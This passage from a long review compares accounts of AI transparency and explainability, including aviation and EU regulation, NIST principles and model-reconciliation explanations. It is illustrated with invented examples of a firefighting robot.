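Lipton concedes that the line between transparency and post hoc explanation is "not absolute", since some post hoc methods are used to find out what a model's parameters do. He also points out that people have none of the three kinds of transparency. When a person explains a decision, the process that produced the explanation may be separate from the one that produced the decision.

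### Five items under four accounts

These researchers have not sorted a common set of messages, but their definitions are clear enough to try applying them to one. The table does this for RescueBot, with an invented forecast and an invented published rule.

| Item | Disclose or clarify | Agent transparency model | Division by time | Division by model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Moving to area 3" | Transparency | Transparency, level 1 | Display transparency | Neither; it is an output |
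| The reason, shown at once: "because it is the closest unsearched area" | Explainability | Transparency, level 2 | Unclear; it is live, but concerns reasoning | Post hoc explanation, unless it comes straight from a rule that people can follow |
| The same reason, given in a debriefing | Explainability | Level 2 in content, but too late for awareness during the task | Explainability | The same as when shown at once |
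| A forecast with its confidence: "80% likely to finish within a minute" | Transparency | Transparency, level 3 | Display transparency | Neither; it is an output |
| The published rule: "search the closest unsearched area first" | Transparency, until somebody uses it to account for a decision | Outside the model, unless the interface shows it | Outside the division, though it helps to build a mental model | Transparency |

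The accounts disagree most about the two reasons and the published rule. Lipton counts the rule as transparency, even though an operator may never read it, but does not count the message that the operator would ask for first. The National Academies committee included this meaning in its list of existing ones, as "algorithmic (logic) transparency", but chose to concentrate on what the person overseeing the system needs.

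"Post hoc" describes where an explanation comes from, not when the operator receives it, so it differs from the committee's "backward-looking", though the two sound alike. If a second program wrote a justification and displayed it at the same instant as the decision, Lipton would still call it post hoc. If a debriefing officer instead read out, hours later, the actual rule the robot had followed, the officer would be appealing to a transparent model.

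### What a designer builds and what an experiment varies

Suppose a fire brigade orders a "transparent" search robot. A supplier who follows Chen and colleagues will design a screen that shows the robot's plan, reasons and forecasts. One who follows Endsley will put the robot's status and forecasts on the live screen and may build a separate tool for reviewing its decisions after the fire. One who follows Lipton has to start much earlier, by choosing a kind of model that people can understand, and might then deliver the robot with hardly any screen. Choosing such a model can reduce the robot's predictive power, and Lipton warns against giving that up unless the need for transparency is real. The supplier also can't easily reverse the choice once the robot is finished.

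The definitions matter just as much for reading experiments. A finding that "transparency helped" may be about plans, reasons, forecasts or some mixture of these. In the studies that the 2018 paper on the agent transparency model describes, the mixtures differ:

- **RoboLeader** is software that helps an operator guide a convoy of robotic vehicles. In the condition called "no transparency", it announced that it recommended a change of route. "Medium transparency" added a reason, such as "Dense fog ahead". "High transparency" added how old the information was, as in "Dense fog ahead, 1 hour".
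- **The Autonomous Squad Member** is a simulated robotic mule that carries supplies for soldiers. Its displays added level 2, level 3 and then uncertainty to level 1. But the level 1 display already showed the strongest current influence on the robot's reasoning.
- **Mercado and colleagues** compared plans alone, plans with reasoning, and plans with reasoning, predictions and uncertainty, in software that proposed routes for unmanned vehicles.
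- **Stowers and colleagues** repeated that study with a modified display, but started with reasoning already on the screen. They then added predictions and, separately, uncertainty.

Under the disclose-or-clarify framework, RoboLeader's "no transparency" condition was transparent, because the software disclosed its recommendation. Medium transparency added an explanation, and high transparency disclosed one more fact about the evidence, its time stamp. What looks like a single scale therefore combines two kinds of addition, so a drop in performance at the top doesn't show that people can have too many reasons. The 2018 paper suggests that the time stamp may have been hard to interpret.

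All of the participants in Stowers and colleagues' study received reasons, so it can't show whether reasons help. Mercado and colleagues' study can, but it added predictions and uncertainty together, so it can't separate their effects. The model's levels are independent, but the mule study and both route-planning studies added them in the same order, so no participant saw a forecast without a reason. If performance rises at level 3, the forecast may have helped by itself or only in combination with the reason.

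The National Academies committee found that transparency studies vary widely in the types of information they include, and it asked for research on which types are most valuable in real time. Until researchers agree on terms, the safest way to read such a study is to check what each screen showed and ignore the names of the conditions.

### Does explainability require transparency?

The sociologist Elena Esposito (2023) thinks a system can be explainable without being transparent. In *Does Explainability Require Transparency?*, she uses "transparency" in roughly Lipton's sense, for a system whose workings are open to anyone with enough skill and information. She points out that computer scientists long used the word for programs that worked so smoothly that users never noticed them. Many researchers assume that an opaque system can't explain itself, and that developers who want explanations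 must therefore accept a less capable system. Esposito wants to get rid of this dilemma.

Esposito bases her argument on how people explain things to each other. She follows the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that thoughts never pass from one person to another, and that each listener constructs an understanding from what the speaker provides. People can explain why they turned left without anyone inspecting their neurons, and they give a different explanation to a child than to a boss. Esposito considers it a double standard to demand more of machines. On her view, an explanation succeeds if the listener understands enough to respond, object or elaborate. The explanation can come from a different process than the decision did, and it will usually contain different information.

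The framework of Verhagen and colleagues requires a system to disclose only the decision it explains. Esposito's explanations meet that requirement, because a listener who asks "why did you turn left?" already knows about the turn. Explainability therefore requires transparency if transparency means disclosing the thing to be explained, but not if it means an open model.

The remaining disagreement is about truth, and Esposito's analogy is weaker here. She is right that nobody needs to see a colleague's neurons, but an operator needs an explanation that is correct at a level of description between neurons and a plausible story. If a firefighter says she went left because she heard a voice, when she actually misread the map, her partner could understand her perfectly and send more people to look for the voice. Most people would call that a bad explanation, however well the conversation went.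 Esposito grants that a successful explanation doesn't guarantee that people will use the system correctly, but she regards this as a separate issue. Operators can't separate the two, because they ask for the reason in order to decide what to do.

A system can give true explanations and still keep most of its model secret. In *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) work on decisions such as loan refusals, where lenders owe applicants an explanation but don't want competitors to copy the model. Their models consist of rules, and each rule is a set of conditions. They call an explanation faithful if it contains every condition in a rule that led to the refusal, possibly along with other conditions that are true of the applicant. Their method chooses the extra conditions so that the explanation applies to as few other people as possible, without exceeding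 a set length.

In their example, the model refuses anyone with an income below 5,000. The reason given to a young applicant is an income below 5,000 and an age of 20 or less. The explanation is correct, since the model refuses everyone who fits that description, but it hides that the model also refuses older people with the same income.

This shows that a company can explain a decision without disclosing the whole model, but that every such explanation still reveals how the model treats a whole group of cases. Zhong and colleagues accept that a persistent attacker will eventually collect enough explanations to build a copy of the model, and they aim only to slow this down.

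The extra conditions would be harmful to an operator. If a robot that avoids all hot rooms explains that it avoided one because the room was hot and on the east side, the firefighter would reasonably expect it to enter hot rooms on the west side. Zhong and colleagues would attach a notice that other reasons may exist, but she still wouldn't know that the east side was irrelevant. A stricter definition, which requires a faithful explanation to name what actually determined the output, would exclude the room's location. The National Academies committee expected a similar conflict in the armed forces, where a system may have to withhold part of its rationale because it is classified, and noted that nobody knew how this would affect users.

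### Which differences are only about words?

Whether reasons belong inside transparency is a question of wording. Level 2 of the agent transparency model and what Verhagen and colleagues call explainability cover the same on-screen text, so a designer could translate a specification from one vocabulary into the other without changing the product. The committee's decision to put explainability under "system transparency" is also a choice of wording. But the choice of vocabulary can make some things easier to forget. Verhagen and colleagues have no separate heading for forecasts, so a designer who works through their "what", "how" and "why" questions could leave out what the robot expects to happen and how sure it is, which Chen and colleagues put in a separate level.

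Researchers disagree about how much reasoning a busy operator can absorb in the middle of a task, a question that experiments can settle for a particular task. Chen and colleagues put reasoning on the live display, whereas the committee expected explanations to help mainly later. Their positions are closer than they may seem, because the committee warned about "extensive" explanations at moments of high workload, and a short reason such as "Dense fog ahead" takes a second to read.

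The accounts also differ in what would prove that a system is transparent. Under the disclose-or-clarify framework, an engineer can check the robot's messages without involving any users. The committee defines transparency as the system's understandability and predictability, so someone has to find out whether operators can understand and predict it. A robot could pass the engineer's check even if no firefighter can read its screen in smoke. A brigade that writes "transparent" into a contract should therefore specify which of these checks the robot has to pass.

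## What do current rules and standards require?

If a fire brigade orders an "explainable" or "transparent" robot, the supplier can choose what either word means. A usable requirement states who must provide what information to whom, under which conditions, and how somebody will check it.

The requirement "The system shall be explainable" does almost none of this. A fire brigade might put that sentence in its contract for a robot like TEAMS, whose software ranks destinations by 22 rules. One supplier might then deliver a log of every rule's value, another might deliver a manual that lists the rules, and a third might display "chosen because it has the highest score" on the screen. All three could claim to have met the requirement, and the brigade would have no grounds for rejecting any of them. None of these would help a firefighter who wants to know why the robot just turned left.

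The brigade could write this instead: "Whenever the robot leaves the route that the operator approved, its screen shall show her the new destination and the main reason for the change within two seconds. The supplier shall demonstrate this in a smoke exercise, and shall show from the software's records that the displayed reason was the real one." A robot can fail this version. The exercise shows whether the message arrives in time, and the records show whether it is true. (The two seconds are invented, and a real brigade would have to find out how long its crews can wait.)

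A checkable requirement may still be the wrong one. If crews mainly want to know which rooms the robot has already searched, it could pass both checks and be of little use to them.

Regulators write rules for products that nobody has designed yet. They can't set one time limit for every machine, so they have to leave some details to others.

### Who needs explanations in aviation?

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has addressed this problem in unusual detail. In March 2024, it published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine-learning applications* (EASA, 2024). The paper sets out what applicants, the companies seeking approval for a product, "should" do. It isn't binding, but EASA can refer to it when certifying a particular product.

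EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an application arrives at its results, with appropriate detail and timing. The definition therefore covers the quality of an explanation as well as its subject, but what counts as "appropriate" depends on who is asking.

EASA divides explainability into two kinds. Development and post-operational explainability is for engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators, who want a detailed view of the system's inner workings. Operational explainability is for the people who use the system at work, such as pilots and air traffic controllers. EASA calls them "end users" because an "operator" in aviation is usually an airline.

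EASA wants recordings that let investigators reconstruct the sequence of an AI system's inputs and outputs and find out when communication between the system and the person using it got worse. An airborne system should store these recordings in memory that can survive a crash.

How much explanation a pilot or controller needs depends on the system's authority, which EASA divides into levels:

- **Level 1A** systems add to what people can perceive, for example by pointing out other air traffic. EASA sees no need for new explanations here, because the work hardly changes.
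- **Level 1B** systems help people decide, for example by recommending an airport to divert to. The pilot needs an explanation in order to use the advice.
- **Level 2A** systems carry out some actions themselves, under a division of tasks that designers fixed in advance.
- **Level 2B** systems can also renegotiate that division during the flight, like a virtual co-pilot.
- **Level 3A** systems act on their own unless a person overrides them, so that person needs enough information to know when to do so.
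- **Level 3B** systems have no end user, and so nobody who needs an operational explanation.

### What a pilot's explanation has to achieve

From Level 1B up, EASA sets separate objectives for the qualities in its definition. The table applies them to software that recommends a diversion, using invented examples.

| Objective | What the applicant should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Decide which outputs call for an explanation | The recommended airport does; the distance to it does not |
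| Clarity | Present explanations in a clear and unambiguous form | "Strong crosswind at destination", not a fault code |
| Relevance | Give what the pilot needs to judge whether the decision is appropriate | The wind and fuel figures behind the recommendation |
| Level of detail | Fit the detail to the task, the situation, the pilot's expertise and her trust in the system | One line in an emergency, a full comparison in cruise |
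| Timing | Define when the explanation appears, and offer more on request | The main reason at once, the rest at the press of a button |
| Validity | Ensure that the explanation is valid | "Crosswind" appears only if it affected the choice |

The relevance objective is the most useful because it ties the explanation to something the pilot has to do. An assessor can give pilots a mixture of good and bad recommendations and see whether the explanations help the pilots tell them apart. EASA suggests that such an explanation might include the system's goal, its reasoning, the trade-offs it made and the sources of its data. For example, two pilots may be looking at weather data from different sources and need to know which one the system used.

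EASA's "explainability" includes disclosing a system's goals and data sources, which Verhagen and colleagues would call transparency. EASA also wants pilots to receive information about unsafe operating conditions in time to take corrective action. A warning that the software is operating outside the conditions it was designed for would meet this objective without giving any reason for a decision.

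EASA asks the applicant to define the relevance, level of detail and timing of explanations, so these objectives are instructions to write a requirement. This makes sense because the applicant knows its product and EASA can't anticipate every cockpit. But it also means the applicant helps set the standard it will be assessed against. An applicant that defines a very short explanation as sufficient can easily meet that standard, unless an assessor challenges the definition.

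EASA does give applicants some guidance on these choices. A system that can lower the undercarriage by itself should notify the crew beforehand, because lowering it changes how the aircraft flies. In a time-critical situation, the explanation may come afterwards. EASA also counts what pilots learn in training as "latent explainability", since they can use it to work out for themselves why a system behaves as it does.

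EASA's guidance on how detailed explanations should be has a weakness. EASA observes that people who trust a system may accept less detail, while people who distrust it may ask for more. But if a designer shortened explanations as trust grew, pilots who trust the system too much would get the least help in noticing a mistake, even though they need it most.

EASA gives validity the least attention, although the other qualities are worth little without it. It describes how an applicant might comply with the requirements for clarity, relevance, detail and timing. Its single sentence on validity does not suggest a means of compliance or state what would make an explanation valid. An applicant could reasonably read that sentence as requiring either a faithful explanation, which identifies what actually determined the output, or merely one that is consistent with the output.

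### Communication has its own objectives

EASA treats teamwork separately from explainability, with one set of objectives for human–AI teaming and another for the means and style of interaction. Communication is "not a paramount capability" at Level 2A, where the system follows a fixed division of tasks and reports what it has done. It becomes paramount at Level 2B, because the pilot and the system have to share information and redistribute tasks as they work. For example, the system might manage speed during a descent while the pilot handles attitude and trim.

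The first three teaming objectives concern situation awareness. The system should build its own picture of the aircraft, its surroundings and the pilot's state, use it to support the pilot's awareness, and help maintain a picture shared with the pilot. EASA calls the system's own picture "situation representation" to avoid personifying the machine. The pilot should also be able to correct the system's picture.

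The fourth objective carries over a rule from human crews that a second person must check certain decisions. The system should ask the pilot for this check early enough for her to intervene. This requires transparency, because the pilot can't check an action without knowing what it will be.

The fifth objective goes further. In complex situations, the system should recognise a poor strategy and argue for a better one. It should also be able to process a refusal and act on it. Arguing for a strategy requires giving reasons, so explainability is part of communication here. But a system that explained itself perfectly would still fail this objective if it ignored the pilot's refusal.

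EASA included this objective because people under stress can fixate on one solution. But they also have little attention for a discussion, and EASA's guidance on level of detail calls for concise explanations in time-critical situations. A designer would therefore have to fit a persuasive argument into very few words, or have the system raise it before the pilot's workload peaks.

EASA's certification rules for large aeroplanes already require companies to design flight decks to help prevent crew errors and manage those that occur. But in its 2024 review, EASA found no equivalent human factors requirements for air traffic management equipment on which it could build rules for AI.

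### What became of the 2025 proposal?

On 10 November 2025, EASA proposed formal specifications on AI trustworthiness in Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. EASA said the proposal aimed to support the safe use of AI in aviation in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. In comments quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA described explainability and human-centred design as key to ensuring that people understand a system's limits and can intervene safely.

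In the same article, CAE, a training company that took part in the rulemaking group, describes the proposed requirements as high-level and independent of any technology. Such rules can apply to both a cockpit assistant and a maintenance tool, but they can't set the number of seconds or the wording of a message, so applicants would still have to decide those details.

EASA has proposed barring certified systems from continuing to learn during operations. Companies would have to train new versions offline and introduce them through controlled, documented changes, which would help operators keep their mental models up to date. A pilot could still encounter a system that behaves differently from the one she trained on, but her airline would have a record of the change and an occasion to tell her about it.

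The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter limits. It opposes giving AI systems even limited operational authority in safety-critical work, and it considers any "black box" unsuitable if people can't understand or track its inputs, processing and decisions. This second demand is close to what Lipton calls transparency, because it concerns the model itself. EASA's objectives for end users concern the information that reaches them, so an applicant might meet them with a separate explanation of an opaque model. The pilots' demand would rule out more systems, but it would also protect better against plausible but false explanations.

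No company has to comply with the proposal yet. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* reported that the public consultation was due to close in February 2026. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) scheduled the agency's decision on the specifications for 2027. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that EASA also planned a second proposal for 2026, to connect the general framework with existing aviation rules. This second proposal was not among the recent publications EASA listed for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026.

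In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper for comment until 12 August. It extends the guidance to Level 3 systems and to more techniques, including reinforcement learning. In its paper for the September conference, EASA (2026) combined "transparency and explainability" into one theme, which covers the information people need to understand a system's function, limits, assumptions and outputs. The combined theme is convenient for discussion between authorities but less precise than the 2024 definition, since a company could satisfy much of it with a good manual.

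### What does the EU AI Act demand?

The AI Act applies across industries. It bans some AI practices and allows "high-risk" systems only if they meet certain requirements. High-risk systems include AI in certain regulated products and AI for listed sensitive uses, such as credit scoring and deciding which emergency calls get a fire engine first. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system or has it developed, from the deployer, who uses it under their own authority. When a fire brigade buys dispatch software, the brigade is the deployer and the dispatcher is the operator.

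Three of its articles bear on explanations, and each has a different recipient.

| Article | Who must act | Who benefits | What they get | Closest concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | Deployer | A system transparent enough to interpret and use properly, with instructions | Transparency |
| 14 | Provider, and in part the deployer | The person overseeing the system | The means to monitor, interpret, override and stop it | Transparency and control |
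| 86 | Deployer | A person affected by certain decisions | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Explainability |

Article 13 is mostly about disclosure. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy and the circumstances in which it may create risks. Where applicable, they must also describe the system's technical ability to provide information that helps explain its output. A provider must therefore tell the deployer about an explanation feature, but it isn't clear that the provider must build one. The article's main requirement, that deployers can interpret the output, resembles the framework of Verhagen and colleagues, in which transparency makes a system interpretable.

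Article 14 comes closer to meeting the operator's needs. Providers must enable the people who oversee a system to understand its abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on machines. A dispatcher will often need the reasons behind an output to do all this, but the article leaves open whether they come from the system, from training or from a separate tool.

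Of the three articles, only Article 86 expressly grants an explanation of an individual decision, and it grants this right to the person affected rather than the operator. That person must face legal or similarly significant effects from the decision and consider that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. If dispatch software helped a brigade decide to send help late, the caller might be able to ask why. The dispatcher, who could have prevented the delay, has no such right while the call is waiting. None of the three articles expressly requires a system to give its operator a reason during the task.

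The high-risk requirements don't apply directly to aircraft, but the EU has to take those requirements into account when it makes aviation rules. Articles 13 and 14 will therefore affect pilots mainly through whatever rules EASA adopts.

Articles 13 and 14 were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The EU's "digital omnibus" on AI moves the date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Commission's proposal for the omnibus did not list Article 86 among the provisions to postpone, but it did postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so it is doubtful that anyone could demand much under Article 86 before those rules apply.

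### NIST's four principles

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops measurements and voluntary standards, so its principles are advice and not law. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Phillips, Hahn and colleagues at NIST separate four things that a single word can easily hide:

- **Explanation:** the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
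- **Meaningful:** the intended recipients can understand them.
- **Explanation accuracy:** the explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output, or how it works.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions for which it was designed, and only when it has enough confidence in its output.

The first principle is deliberately weak. A system can satisfy it by giving any reason, even a wrong or unintelligible one. The next two principles address those faults, so the list is useful for finding what an explanation lacks. The robot that reports "chosen because it has the highest score" meets the first principle and perhaps the third, but gives the firefighter almost no information.

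Phillips and colleagues are clearer than EASA about validity, because they state what an explanation has to be accurate about. They also distinguish the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision. For example, a robot could correctly report that it entered a room because it detected a victim there, even if the "victim" was a coat. However, none of their four principles is specifically about timing, so a system could meet all four with an explanation that arrives after the operator has had to act.

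NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) associates transparency with what happened, explainability with how the system made a decision, and interpretability with why it made that decision and what the decision means for the user. A contract that cites this framework and requires only explainability could therefore leave out why the system made a decision, which is what an operator most wants to know.

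### Two guides to writing the requirement

Developers still have to turn these principles into written requirements for a specific system, and two guides can help. MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, produced the *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) for developers who rarely use the research on teamwork. It sorts general requirements under ten themes and describes how to adapt them to a specific system.

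None of the guide's themes is called explainability. Observability covers both what the machine is doing and the information sources and calculations behind its recommendations, so it combines facts with reasons. Calibrated trust covers when to rely on the machine. Predictability covers the machine's intentions and the likely future, so designers who use the guide are unlikely to forget forecasts.

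McDermott and colleagues recommend adapting the general requirements through interviews of about 90 minutes with at least three to five experts in each role. A system for a pilot, a co-pilot and a mission manager would therefore need at least nine interviews. Developers then analyse the notes and write requirements from them. For example, if firefighters report that they keep meeting a robot in doorways, a general requirement to show the machine's intentions might become a requirement to show which door the robot will use.

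*A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) sorts 361 existing requirements from 14 sources, including standards, regulations and research papers, into six broad categories with 21 subcategories. MITRE's guide was among the sources, but the taxonomy builds on a NASA standard instead, because MITRE's requirements are intentionally generic and NASA's describe concrete interactions, such as announcing a change of mode.

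Two of the six categories come close to the distinctions between transparency, explainability and communication, but don't match them. "Information sharing and awareness" covers status and data that keep people informed without steering their actions. "Communication and decision support" covers recommendations, alerts and explanations that influence a choice. RescueBot's message "Moving to area 3" would belong to the first category, and "You should pick up the man in area 3" would belong to the second, with or without a reason. A designer who worked only from the broad categories could therefore specify only alerts and requests under the second and never require an explanation.

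To test the taxonomy, Mavridou and colleagues consulted five experts and assembled a second collection of 448 requirements from 19 other sources. They could classify 412 of these, about 92%. This is good evidence that the categories cover the requirements people already write down, but it can't show that those requirements are the right ones, because a need omitted from every standard would be missing from both collections.

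The two guides are most useful together. A brigade could compare its draft contract with the taxonomy and find, for example, that the contract doesn't require the robot to report when it lacks the data for a recommendation. It could then use MITRE's interviews to find out how crews would want to be told this during a search, and base the requirement on their answers.

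## What must an explanation contain to be useful to an operator?

MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, could account for every step of its reasoning, but its explanations left out much of what doctors and students needed. Researchers at Stanford University built it to identify the bacteria behind an infection and recommend antibiotics. It used rules supplied by medical experts and explained itself by printing those rules in English. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the idea came from a debugging command that Edward Shortliffe had added to display the current rule in programming code. The research group realised that doctors could use the same display if it were in English.

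In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe a sample session in which MYCIN asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. A doctor who types WHY sees the program's current goal (to find the organism's category), three facts already established, and the rule that needs the answer. Typing WHY again shows the next goal in the chain. HOW works in the other direction and shows where a fact came from, which may be another rule or the doctor's answer to an earlier question.

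These explanations were faithful, because they named the rules that determined the output. But when Clancey tried to teach medical students with them, he found that they left out the reasons for the rules, as he describes in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*. For example, one rule forbids prescribing tetracycline to children under eight, but doesn't mention that the drug settles in growing bones and can blacken a child's permanent teeth. Without that reason, a doctor can't weigh the harm to the teeth against a dangerous infection, and can only obey the rule or ignore it.

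MYCIN also couldn't give a sensible reason for the order of its questions. It tried the rules for each goal in numerical order, so one question often came before another only because somebody had entered its rule earlier.

Few doctors adopted systems like MYCIN. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for DARPA's explainable AI programme, reports that expert users did not understand the reasoning behind the recommendations. In one ranking of 15 abilities that people wanted from such systems, explaining decisions came first and never making a wrong diagnosis came fourteenth. But MYCIN also had practical problems that better explanations would not have fixed. A consultation took 20 minutes, somebody had to enter all the data by hand, and the wards had no computer terminals. The National Academies also credit MYCIN's printed rules with improving trust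 and insight, so the approach had some value even though it was incomplete.

### When does a statement become an explanation?

Mueller and colleagues conclude that whether a text or diagram explains anything depends on the combination of what the system offers, what the person already knows and believes, the situation and its immediate demands, and the person's goal.

What an explanation must contain depends on what the operator already knows and is trying to do. Suppose a search robot turns round and displays "Door 4 blocked". A firefighter who knows that door 4 is the only way to the stairs will understand why it turned, but one who has never seen the floor plan won't. A technician investigating why the robot mistook an open door for a blocked one needs more than this message, though it is enough for someone choosing the robot's next destination.

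"Door 4 blocked" only discloses information, in Verhagen and colleagues' terms, because it states a single fact. But Mueller and colleagues point out that purely descriptive statements can also explain.

A weakness of this account is that a false reason might qualify as an explanation if it happened to keep a firefighter out of a dangerous room. Mueller and colleagues count something as an explanation only if it has a good effect, and they accept that people may prefer a simple and even misleading explanation if it helps them avoid an error.

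### Which contents support which decisions?

An explanation's usefulness depends on the person's goal, so a designer can start from the decision the operator has to make. The table uses invented messages from a search robot.

| Content | Example | Decision it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for an action | "Turning back: debris in corridor" | Accept the action, overrule it or clear the debris |
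| Why not an alternative | "Side door is nearer but too narrow" | Insist on her own choice or drop it |
| Confidence and its source | "Possible victim, 60%: camera blurred" | Act now or check first |
| Limits and likely errors | "Misses people under blankets" | Which rooms to search again |
| Expected consequences | "Detour leaves 5 minutes of battery" | Whether the plan fits the rest of the operation |
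| What has changed | "Since Monday's update, avoids wet floors" | Which old expectations to give up |

Software that explains a machine learning system's output often lists the features, or inputs, that affected it most. *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a European project that did this for predictions of take-off delays. Red bars showed factors that increased the delay and green bars showed factors that reduced it. Air traffic controllers compared three methods of producing these charts and preferred one, but criticised all three because the charts did not convey why the chosen features mattered for their work.

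A feature list shows which factors are associated with an output, but people usually want to know how one thing causes another. Mueller and colleagues cite an experiment on explanations of why some museum visitors donate. Participants preferred the explanation that seeing faces makes visitors more generous to the explanation that visitors to the portrait gallery donate more often. Similarly, "too hot for the battery" is more useful to a firefighter than "temperature: 40% of the score". However, a system that has learned only a correlation has no mechanism to report, and a designer who adds one for clarity is making it up.

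A confidence figure is hard to use without its source. The National Academies distinguish four kinds of uncertainty, which can all affect a robot's report of a victim behind a window:

- **Data:** the camera image may be blurred, out of date or in conflict with another sensor. The operator can get a better image.
- **Comprehension:** the image may be sharp, but the software may have mistaken a coat for a person. A clearer image won't help much, so somebody should look.
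- **Projection:** there may certainly be a person, but nobody knows how soon the fire will reach the room. The operator has to decide how much of a margin to allow.
- **Decision:** all of this may be clear, and the rescue through the window may still fail. The operator can prepare a second way in.

A display that showed only "60%" would leave her to guess which of these responses to choose. This may be part of the reason why research on displaying confidence has had mixed results. The National Academies cite studies in which information about uncertainty improved performance, others in which it did not increase trust, and one in which people took longer to decide when the displayed confidence was high. (A display that failed to increase trust may still have done its job, if the system did not deserve more.)

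An operator also needs to know when the system is likely to be wrong. Mueller and colleagues regard an explanation as successful if it lets people predict what a system will do, including its mistakes. The system often can't supply this information, which then has to come from the developers' tests. For example, a robot that doesn't recognise people under blankets will not report low confidence when it misses one, because it has detected nothing.

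Explaining errors can also backfire. In a 2003 study that Mueller and colleagues quote, people who knew why a decision aid might err trusted and relied on it more, even when the trust was unwarranted. Perhaps an error seems less alarming when people know the reason for it. A firefighter therefore needs to be told when the robot fails, such as when there are blankets, and not just that its camera has trouble with covered shapes.

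After an update, a complete list of changes would make it hard for a crew to find the few that matter to them. The National Academies suggest that researchers look for quick ways to convey what has changed, perhaps by comparing it with what people previously understood. For example, crews who count on the robot to cross wet floors should hear about the change in the table's last row before the next fire. The change won't affect the habits of crews who never noticed how the robot handled wet floors.

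### Why this and not that?

In 2017 Tim Miller, a computer scientist, reviewed social science research on how people explain things to each other. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) summarises the three properties that Miller considered most important. Explanations are contrastive, because people want to know why one thing happened and not another. They are selective, because people pick out a few causes from the many that contributed. They are social, because the explainer takes into account what the listener believes.

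The alternative in a contrastive question is called the foil, and people often leave it unspoken. "Why did the robot go to the kitchen?" could mean "rather than to the basement" or "rather than back outside". The answer to the first question may be that the basement is empty, and the answer to the second may be that the battery is still full. An explainer who knows the foil can leave out everything the two options have in common. Mueller and colleagues note that this makes a contrastive explanation simpler than a full causal account.

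The foil in a contrastive explanation has to be the alternative the operator had in mind. The chart in TEAMS that compares the best and worst destinations is a contrastive explanation built from features, but a firefighter who favored the second-best destination learns little from it. MYCIN could also answer some questions about why it had not reached a particular conclusion, by showing what had prevented it from using the relevant rules. These answers used the right foil but still consisted of rules.

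Selecting and adapting explanations means leaving things out, both to save time and to avoid confusing the operator. Mueller and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of conversation, point out that explaining something a person already understands can suggest that they have misunderstood it. For example, a firefighter who reads that her robot is avoiding a room "because it is on fire" may wonder what else the robot's behavior could have meant.

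People who work together under time pressure rarely phrase their questions as "why?". In *Analysing Explanation-Related Interactions in Collaborative Perception-Cognition-Communication-Action* (Roig Vilamala, Furby and colleagues, 2024), teams of two to four people had 20 minutes to find dangerous objects in a simulated building and carry them to a goal area. The players' sensors differed in how accurately they recognised danger, and some objects were too heavy for one person. Four researchers labelled 1,000 of the players' typed messages. No three of them agreed that any message asked for or gave a justification.

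Players mostly exchanged sensor readings, confirmations and updates on what they were doing. A typical reading marked an object as probably dangerous, with a 72.5% chance that the sensor was right. The game had a button for sending these readings, which partly explains why they were common. Still, players used them to discuss whether an object was dangerous, so evidence and confidence largely served as reasons. This probably worked because everyone knew the task and could work out what a reading implied. An operator who doesn't know how a robot weighs its evidence will find that harder.

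### Correcting the operator's picture

Model reconciliation turns Miller's three properties into a procedure for systems that make plans. It assumes that an operator finds a plan strange when her picture of the situation differs from the system's. The system therefore explains the plan by correcting only the parts of her picture that matter to the plan.

The system and the operator each have a model of the facts of the situation, the goals and the available actions. Every plan has a score in each model, such as the minutes it takes, and lower is better. The system chooses the plan with the lowest score in its own model. If another plan scores lower in the operator's model, she will wonder why the system didn't choose it. An explanation is a set of corrections to her model after which no plan in it scores lower than the system's. Chakraborti and colleagues call such an explanation complete,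 and the one with the fewest corrections "minimally complete".

Suppose an operator oversees a system that directs fire engines. She knows three routes to a fire and expects the engine to take the bridge. The system sends it by the valley road because the bridge is closed.

| Route | Operator's picture | After the correction "the bridge is closed" |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 10 minutes | Impossible |
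| Valley road | 14 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Detour by the next bridge | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |

The system also has two other facts that she lacks: a riverside footpath has flooded, and the car park behind the fire station is full. It can find the smallest explanation in four steps:

1. It lists the differences between the two models. There are three: the bridge, the footpath and the car park.
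2. It checks whether its plan is already the best one in her model. It isn't, because 14 minutes is worse than 10.
3. It tries each correction alone and works out the best route again. With the footpath or the car park corrected, the bridge still wins. With the bridge corrected, the valley road wins.
4. It stops there, because one correction is enough, and reports only that the bridge is closed.

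The resulting explanation is contrastive because it shows why the valley road beats every other route, selective because it leaves out two facts, and social because it depends on what this operator believes. If she wrongly thought the detour took 12 minutes, mentioning the closure alone would not convince her, so the system would also have to correct that figure.

Chakraborti and colleagues compare this with two simpler kinds of explanation. One gives all the differences, so the operator would also hear about the footpath and the car park. The other gives only the differences about actions in the chosen plan. In this example there are none, because the operator is right about the valley road. She would learn nothing and still think the engine should have taken the bridge. So even an accurate description of the chosen plan can fail to explain the choice.

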